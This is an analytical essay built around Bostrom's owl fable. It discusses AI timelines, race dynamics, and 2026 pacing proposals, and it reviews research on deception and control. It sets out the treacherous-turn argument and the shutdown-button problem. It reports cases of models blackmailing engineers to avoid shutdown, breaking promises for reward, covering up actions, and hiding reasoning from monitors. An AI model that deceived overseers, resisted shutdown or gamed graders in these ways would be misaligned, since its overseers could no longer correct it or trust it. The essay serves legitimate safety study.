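In 2015 a common reply to Bostrom was that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, granted that the field would one day have to confront deep philosophical questions. He had explored them decades before in a brief paper, and had decided the problem was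 too remote to think about productively. He added that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years.

This objection is valid in form, but its strength depends on how accurate the forecast behind it is. In the example, the latest safe time to start on taming is the search time plus the grace period, minus the taming time. If the egg were 40 years away, the sparrows could wait 27 years before starting, but if it were 10 years away, they should have started three years ago.

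Forecasts of AI progress were not good. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that machines would not be able to describe the content of an image without another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Hinton, who now compares AI to a tiger cub, said in 2015 that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070."

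Progress since then has been much faster than Feigenbaum or Etzioni expected. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Etzioni's ten years ran out in 2025, and he was wrong about the date. This doesn't refute his other claim, that nobody could have thought productively about the problem so far in advance.

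The AI researcher David McAllester had been more cautious. He led a panel on long-term questions at a 2009 meeting of AI researchers in Asilomar, California. Most participants doubted there would be an intelligence explosion and concluded that near-term concerns deserved more attention. McAllester told Khatchadourian that he was still uncomfortable saying he was 99% certain that we were safe for fifty years. That doubt is enough to support starting early, because people who can't rule out an early intelligence explosion can't know that they have time to wait.

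Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the same point to his colleagues with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, was irritated, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Another flock will fetch the egg

A rival flock would give Pastus his best reason to hurry, and Bostrom had long taken that possibility seriously. In 1998 he predicted that people would build superhuman machines if they could guarantee that the machines would never harm anyone, and probably even if they couldn't. He argued that every step would be profitable, that armed forces had their own reasons to want the technology, and that there was no natural place to stop. A ban would have to overcome short-term profit, ideology, curiosity and the desire for what such machines could do.

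At the Royal Society, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, and Hinton gave curiosity as his reason, saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet," they go ahead with it and argue about what to do only after they have succeeded. Pastus proposed the same order, with the egg first and the taming later, but he gave a reason for it that Oppenheimer's account lacks.

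Bostrom predicted such behavior but did not recommend it. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview from around the time of the book, he said that a sane and globally organized humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. According to the review in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, he wanted a worldwide research collaboration so that no leading country or group would try to rush ahead.

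In the book, Bostrom also discusses the familiar claim that blocking research is futile because someone will do it anyway. He observes that scientists almost never use this argument to turn down extra funding, though it would apply equally well there.

In the example, a race with another flock further strengthens the case for starting on taming today. If the rival flock will find an egg in year 8, the grace period ends in year 10, and sparrows who start today will be 5 years late instead of 3. But the race also makes it harder to slow the search. If the rival is six months behind, a flock that stops searching delays the first owl by only about six months, and that owl will belong to the rival.

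RogerDearnaley illustrated the dilemma with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a developer thinks things have roughly an 80% chance of going well when it races and a 60% chance when others race without it, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but every developer can assume that the 80% applies to itself. The calculation also leaves out how much one developer's racing speeds up the others. Both problems would be smaller if the developers slowed down together.

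### Does any developer put taming first?

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later reached 1,171. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

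The signatories also described a race in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, much as Scronkfinkle does not ask the flock to give up the owl. But Scronkfinkle wants to work on taming, while the letter is about a way to slow the search.

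That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The government could block dangerous training or releases. To limit how fast AI is used to improve AI, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to make future models more capable.

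The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to the grace period, because it targets the feedback that could make a takeoff fast. But Amodei opposes pausing AI development, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

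Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation should meet a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

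Here a developer did delay an AI system until it had done some safety work. Archimedes, another LessWrong commenter, wondered whether the delay was just a gap in the training schedule. Jacob Young replied that if the delay were a sham, an insider would probably expose it after such a public statement.

A real delay may still be a small one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

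- The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model underestimates this slightly.
- A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4.
- A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, on the generous assumption that it covered every small improvement to a model, would postpone the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months.

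The six-week delay is estimated to postpone the egg by only a few days because the company's other research continues in the meantime. That estimate doesn't count the taming done during the delay. For the model that Anthropic held back, six weeks of work on security and alignment could matter more than the estimate suggests. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal.

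OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as calling for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people and requiring each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This is Scronkfinkle's order of work, applied one stage at a time. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House, and there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

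David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, criticized the campaign in September by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The conservative site Townhall welcomed his challenge in Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down a little without permission. But a company that waits much longer than its rivals loses its lead, and somebody else builds the next model.

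In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies were asking for rules that startups could not afford. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to audits and risk assessments if lawmakers apply them to small models. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would burden the leading companies most because it applies only to models significantly more capable than existing ones.

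The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports stronger regulation but doubts the strategy behind Anthropic's campaign. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its competitors to adopt them, which he calls a "race to the top." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to keep that influence, and so makes its competitors race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate," so he thinks the better practices it spreads do not justify the extra speed.

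## Can anyone learn to tame an owl without having one?

Bostrom concedes in the fable that taming is hard to study without an owl. If the birds who stay behind can't learn anything without one, starting early, as Scronkfinkle wants, doesn't help.

### Practicing on young owls

John_Maxwell, a commenter in the 2014 reading group run by KatjaGrace, thought research into controlling owls would probably yield little without a young owl to experiment on, like zoology without animals. In this commenter's view, the sparrows should instead "precommit to kill the young owl before it got too large," learn what they could from it, and repeat this with many owlets until they could control owls reliably. The precommitment matters because a half-grown owl that already carries twigs would be hard to give up.

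Luke Muehlhauser answered under the name lukeprog. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the control problem, so he had a professional stake in the answer. He first asked whether all the sparrows would be so cautious. This is a good question, because a flock that kills its owlets on time does nothing about a second flock that keeps one. He then granted that work without an owl is hard, and listed people who had done something like it:

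- Physicists and computer scientists do quantum computing research without quantum computers.
- Butler Lampson started work on covert channels, which are hidden ways for a program to leak information, decades before anyone exploited them in the wild.
- Alan Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed.
- NASA does a great deal of analysis before it launches a Mars rover, which it can't test in its final environment.

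Elsewhere in the discussion, NxGenSentience suggested a young owl that could never grow up. The first human-level machines would have their programs largely fixed in chips and no network connection, so they could not rewrite themselves. leplen replied that people who had learned enough to build such a machine would probably know enough to go further. Sebastian_Hagen added that competition would keep people researching stronger AI. Both replies are about how long people would settle for a stunted owl, and neither counts against learning from one.

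### How close are the precedents?

Quantum computing is the most impressive of Muehlhauser's examples. Peter Shor published a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers in 1994 and a way to correct errors in quantum memory in 1995, when nobody had a machine that could run either. A small laboratory device factored 15 in 2001. But Shor knew the rules that any quantum computer must obey, because physicists had worked out quantum mechanics decades earlier. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a training procedure determines the goals of the resulting system.

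Turing's case is closer to what a theorist of AI control would want. In 1936 he proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. That holds for all the computers built since, including kinds he did not foresee. Results this general are rare, though, and they leave most practical questions open, such as how to find the bug in a particular program.

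Unlike the sparrows, who had no owl to study, Lampson had working computers with many users when he described covert channels in 1973. He used what he knew about them to anticipate a kind of attack he had not seen. His work is the precedent that best fits AI safety research today, and it supports a middle course in which researchers practice on the systems they have and think ahead about the ones they don't.

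The Mars example is weaker than it looks. Engineers landed the Curiosity rover in 2012 without ever testing the whole landing sequence on Earth, but they had tested the parts and knew the gravity and atmosphere of Mars from earlier missions. NASA could also try again after a failure. It lost two Mars craft in 1999, one after a mix-up between metric and imperial units, and went on to launch others. Bostrom expects no second attempt with a superintelligence. Unlike a planet, an owl might also behave differently because it is being studied.

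So research without the object is possible, though the best examples had a solid theory to start from. John_Maxwell's doubt can go into the earlier arithmetic. Let *f* be how much a year of work without an owl is worth, as a fraction of a year with one. The flock then succeeds if

*f* × search time + grace period ≥ taming time.

With the same 10-year search and 15 years of taming, and a grace period of 10 years, the sparrows finish just in time if work without an owl is half as productive as work with one. If it is a fifth as productive, they finish 3 years late, compared with 5 years late if they wait for the egg. Even slow work is worth doing if those two or three birds have no better use for their time.

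If *f* is zero, early work is useless and the outcome depends entirely on the grace period. A flock with a short grace period then can't tame its first owl no matter when it starts work, so Pastus is still wrong that it should look for an egg, unless it can make the period longer. John_Maxwell's plan does this in effect, because each owlet the sparrows kill in time gives them a new grace period with the next one. The plan works if what they learn from owlets is also true of adults.

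### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues in his eighth chapter that it may not be. He considers the proposal to keep an AI in a closed environment, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it is friendly and cooperative. The flaw, he thinks, is that good behavior in the box is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. His argument for what he calls the treacherous turn runs roughly like this:

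1. An AI has a final goal that conflicts with what people want.
2. It becomes able to understand its situation, including the fact that people are watching and will change it or shut it down if they dislike what they see.
3. While it is weak, it would lose an open conflict, so cooperation serves its goal better than resistance.
4. It therefore behaves well. As it gets smarter it behaves even better, because it is better at working out what people want to see.
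5. People take the improving record as evidence of safety and give it more freedom and power.
6. Once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters, it has no more reason to cooperate, and it pursues its goal openly.

The AI's goal stays the same throughout. Only its prospects change between the fourth step and the sixth, so an observer who sees only its behavior gets no warning.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an owlet is friendly if unfriendly owlets understand the test. Suppose the sparrows think an owlet is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and friendly owlets always pass. If 10% of unfriendly owlets would also pass, a pass raises the probability that the owlet is friendly from 50% to about 91%. If unfriendly owlets understand the test and 95% of them pass, a pass raises it only to about 51%. The owlet being tested behaves the same way in both cases.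 The cases differ only in how an unfriendly owlet would have acted, which the sparrows can't observe.

Bostrom also describes how experience could give people misplaced confidence. He imagines years in which automated vehicles and drones have accidents, but smarter versions have fewer. People would conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they would be right until the systems became smart enough that further gains in intelligence made them more dangerous.

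He also describes a version without deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may start by doing useful work, because that is the best method it has. When it becomes more capable, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain is a surer way. Searching the earlier system for hidden intentions would have revealed none. This version deserves more attention than it gets, because it requires only a badly chosen goal and a new way to pursue it.

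The argument depends on an owlet learning to hide its aims before it gives them away, but there may be a clumsy stage in which it tries and fails. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this alternative a "sordid stumble" and thought it more likely. If he is right, John_Maxwell's experiments would catch most bad owls young. Even then, the sparrows would have to do more than correct the owlet, because punishing it for a clumsy deception might teach it to deceive better.

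A young AI system that is too simple to understand that people are testing it shows its real dispositions, but a mature system may not share them. A more capable young system is a better guide to the mature one, but its answers are less trustworthy because it may recognize the test.

### What became of the theorists

If practice on owlets can mislead, there is reason to try theory, and MIRI worked on theory for longer than anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2014 it was probably the group most like the sparrows who stayed behind.

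Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda at the end of that year. They pointed out that in 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess, and engineers then spent decades finding shortcuts that ran on real hardware. But nobody could write a program for an AI that reliably does what people intend, even with unlimited computing power. MIRI wanted to solve that version of the problem first, because it thought that people who don't know how to solve a problem with infinite resources are confused about the problem.

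One of its problems was the off switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI with one goal for normal operation and another, shutting down, that takes over when somebody presses a button. If the AI expects to get more out of the first goal, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it expects to get more out of the second, it has a reason to press the button itself or trick someone into pressing it. Balancing the two goals so that the AI doesn't care which one applies is the obvious fix, but it also leaves the AI with no reason to keep the button working or to give one to any new system it builds. The four found no fully satisfactory solution.

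In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, MIRI's best-known mathematical result. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities over time. It resembles a market in which no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

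In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it wrote that this effort had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it was now putting public communication and policy first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It also said it would work toward an international halt to the development of more capable AI systems. In the fable's terms, these sparrows had concluded that learning to tame an owl would take far too long, and went after the flock to stop the search for an egg.

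This is evidence against developing the theory before the machine exists, and it comes from the people with the least motive to supply it. It is weaker than it might seem, because MIRI never had more than a few dozen people and much of its early work concerned agents with explicitly written goals. Engineers instead built large neural networks, which have no line of code where anyone could write down what to do about an off switch. The theorists did better at identifying problems than at solving them. Ten years after *Corrigibility* described why an AI might resist being turned off, laboratories were testing whether language models would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

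### The laboratories' case for having the owl

The leading AI companies took John_Maxwell's side. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that progress on them is difficult or impossible without access to such systems. It added that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory with only small ones could not test them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the same year, OpenAI argued for releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from each, so that people would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right."

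That would answer Bostrom's worry about having only one chance, if the takeoff is slow. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once AGI exists. The experiments below also confirm part of the claim, since nobody could have run them on the AI of 2014.

But the companies earn money from the systems this argument supports building, which is a reason to examine it closely. It shows that safety researchers need access to capable models, but not that each company has to build the most capable one, or that the next model should arrive before anyone has finished studying the last. The companies also left out the half of John_Maxwell's plan in which the young owls are killed before they get too large. They sell their models and use them to help build more capable ones.

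### Reasons carry further than examples

The best news from practice concerns a failure Anthropic found in its own Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training would stop this and whether the improvement would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

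They first generated thousands of dilemmas very similar to those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to do wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct, across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

The next set of transcripts showed the same good conduct with better explanations. While generating them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The model's answers now discussed why the tempting action was wrong, while earlier answers had often ignored it. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

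The most efficient method used training conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or dodging oversight and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful reply in line with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modeled on the test, with misconduct at about 1%. By far the most important step in preparing the data was the last, in which Claude reread each reply against the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

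| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|
| None of the below | 22% |
| Examples of refusing, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples of refusing, with reasons | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its conduct, which helps reveal whether a model has merely learned the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on dilemmas like those in the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models without that training.

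Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with fiction. They suspect that a model facing an unfamiliar dilemma falls back on what it learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction in which they behave badly. Misconduct increased when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So they trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs, few of which involved anything like blackmail. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller type of model, the benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring process strengthens behavior that scores well.

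All this favors practice, because a theorist without a language model would probably not have discovered that training a model on thousands of uplifting stories makes it less likely to commit blackmail, or that training it to advise other people works better than having it rehearse the right answer. Some of the results surprised the researchers, who admit they can't fully explain why several of the methods work.

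Other experiments show why the missing explanation is a problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the developer wants them to behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Developers can therefore use such documents to shape a model's values, but good examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

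### Right behavior for the wrong reason

Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior, so their results can't rule out a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, looked for this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be the scoring process in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

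Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for high scores and a model that aims to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Asking a model to choose between high scores and its developers' intent doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the question as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

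So the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader rewards some behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the two:

grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it and the leadership opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership favors it.

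A model that cares only about the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap, and one that cares only about its grader would have a large positive gap. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too and adopt it for that reason.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of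 the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

The 9% is the most unsettling of these figures because that copy's honesty depended on a belief about marks. Someone who tested only that copy would have found it mostly honest, and more honest than either copy of the early version, and might have concluded that further training had improved the model's character.

The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports checks on the method. The researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. They also tried it on a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. That version's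 average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The result covers only coding tasks and a few tests of honesty, and the versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets. A reward-seeker is also much less ambitious than the AI in Bostrom's eighth chapter. It may seek only a high score and have no plans for when it becomes powerful. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, but they can't tell the two apart with their measure. The second kind is closer to a treacherous turn. They describe deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly in training and very differently in use, as the limiting case.

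The theorists deserve credit for anticipating the o3 result. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a system might behave well under observation because it understands its observers, and that more capable systems would be better at this. The o3 result is a modest version of that pattern in a real system. But measuring it took hands-on work that nobody could do with an owl. AI researchers can return a model to an earlier stage of training, make two copies, and give each a different belief about what its trainers reward. Sparrows could do none of this with an owlet, so AI models are much better to learn from than John_Maxwell's young owls, even allowing for some deceit.

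These experiments also didn't require the newest systems. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the o3 run also used a model well behind the frontier by July 2026. Somebody had to build those models first, so the laboratories' argument holds for models of that strength. It is a less convincing reason to hurry on to the next generation while researchers can still learn this much from the previous one.

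### Are today's models owlets?

Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic and helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment in 2019. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned," and that he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values more than a typical human's. He also remained very worried about future systems. These views are consistent if he thinks current models are a poor guide to future ones, as young owls might be to adult owls.

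Today's models are like owlets in that people can still correct them. Kutasov and colleagues judge that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. It is less certain that today's models are the same species as a future superintelligence. If developers reach superintelligence by extending present methods, a current model is a young owl, and lessons about training data and graders should partly carry over. If superintelligence takes a very different design, current models are more like the crow chick Pastus suggests as an alternative, and working with them would still teach researchers something about powerful AI.

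Current models are also no longer as easy to read as an innocent owlet would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, changed course over the past year. The team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, the laboratory goal closest to the theorists' ambition. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving problems directly and measuring the results.

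Part of Lindsey's reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and somebody has to find out why. Goertzel's account would lead us to expect clumsy episodes like these, and they gave people a chance to investigate, though people can't count the attempts they failed to catch.

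Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the same company seven months earlier, showed that training can carry over to new situations. This is easier to reconcile with Lindsey's view because the paper also found that the most natural training method fixed the model's behavior on the test but did little elsewhere. Lindsey's view is the better guide to what a developer should assume about a model it has just trained.

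His other concern is that researchers are losing the simplest way to check language models, which they have relied on: reading the reasoning that models often write out before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore building monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

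## Has Bostrom changed his mind about the order?

Bostrom has partly changed his mind. Twelve years after the fable, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argued that people alive today would often do best if developers reached AGI quickly and then paused briefly before deploying it in full. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In the fable's terms, the sparrows should fetch the egg soon, then wait before letting the owl move freely around the nest.

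Bostrom still thinks a superintelligence might kill everyone. But in this working paper, subtitled *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, he also counts the harm of going without one, though only to people who already exist.

### A risky operation

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who refuse superintelligence go on dying of disease, aging and accidents, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

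Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill him on the table, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends partly on his tolerance for risk and whether a more skillful surgeon will be available later.

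One of Bostrom's targets is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies at once and nobody comes after them, while Bostrom means that people die one at a time, most of them in old age, and leave children behind.

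Nothing in the fable corresponds to the heart disease. If the flock had been dying of something that only an owl could cure, Pastus would have had a much better reason to hurry.

### Who counts

Bostrom can treat the two meanings alike because he adopts a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this stance, extinction is bad because it takes away the few decades that each living person had left. An impersonal stance also counts everyone who might live later, so it treats extinction as far worse than eight billion ordinary deaths because extinction also prevents all future generations.

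He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the possibility that we live in a simulation, the moral status of digital minds, and trade between superintelligences. He believes they are important but finds them harder to handle.

Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal stance too in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but dropped it because the paper was getting too long. In a note at the top of the LessWrong copy, he says this second analysis might never get done, and warns that finding the best date all things considered would require factors he doesn't cover.

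### Why 97%?

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch goes badly, the model assumes that everyone dies immediately.

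Let *p* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *p* is below about 97.1%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. Bostrom also works out a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging proves hard to treat, and the limit falls to 33.3%. That is still a far higher risk than most people would accept for a new drug, but it is the better starting point for anyone who doubts that a machine could abolish aging.

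A LessWrong commenter noticed a disturbing consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the launch is worth it by this rule, though most people would call it an atrocity. A defender could answer that if nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in the original gamble. That is true, but it gives us more reason to distrust the original gamble than to accept this launch.

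### Waiting for a better surgeon

The choice between now and never leaves out the option Scronkfinkle cares about, waiting while safety research makes progress. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that the chance of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting another year then makes the launch safer, but each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch. The best launch date comes when the next year's gain in safety no longer outweighs those deaths.

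For readers who want the formula, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If a fraction *g* of the remaining risk disappears each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

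If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching today gives everyone an even chance of a very long life. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then, the risk has fallen to about 19% and about 21% of today's people have died, so the chance of living to see a successful launch is roughly 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%. After that, more people die from waiting than are saved by it, as long as only living people count.

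These are some of Bostrom's results for other cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | never |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

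Long waits make sense only when the risk starts out high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if there is almost none, people die during the wait without the risk falling much.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, which changes some of the answers a great deal. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best option in the table is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future, distant centuries lose most of their appeal and the best wait becomes 29.1 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is 4.4 years. These changes support Bostrom's advice in the LessWrong note not to fixate on the specific numbers.

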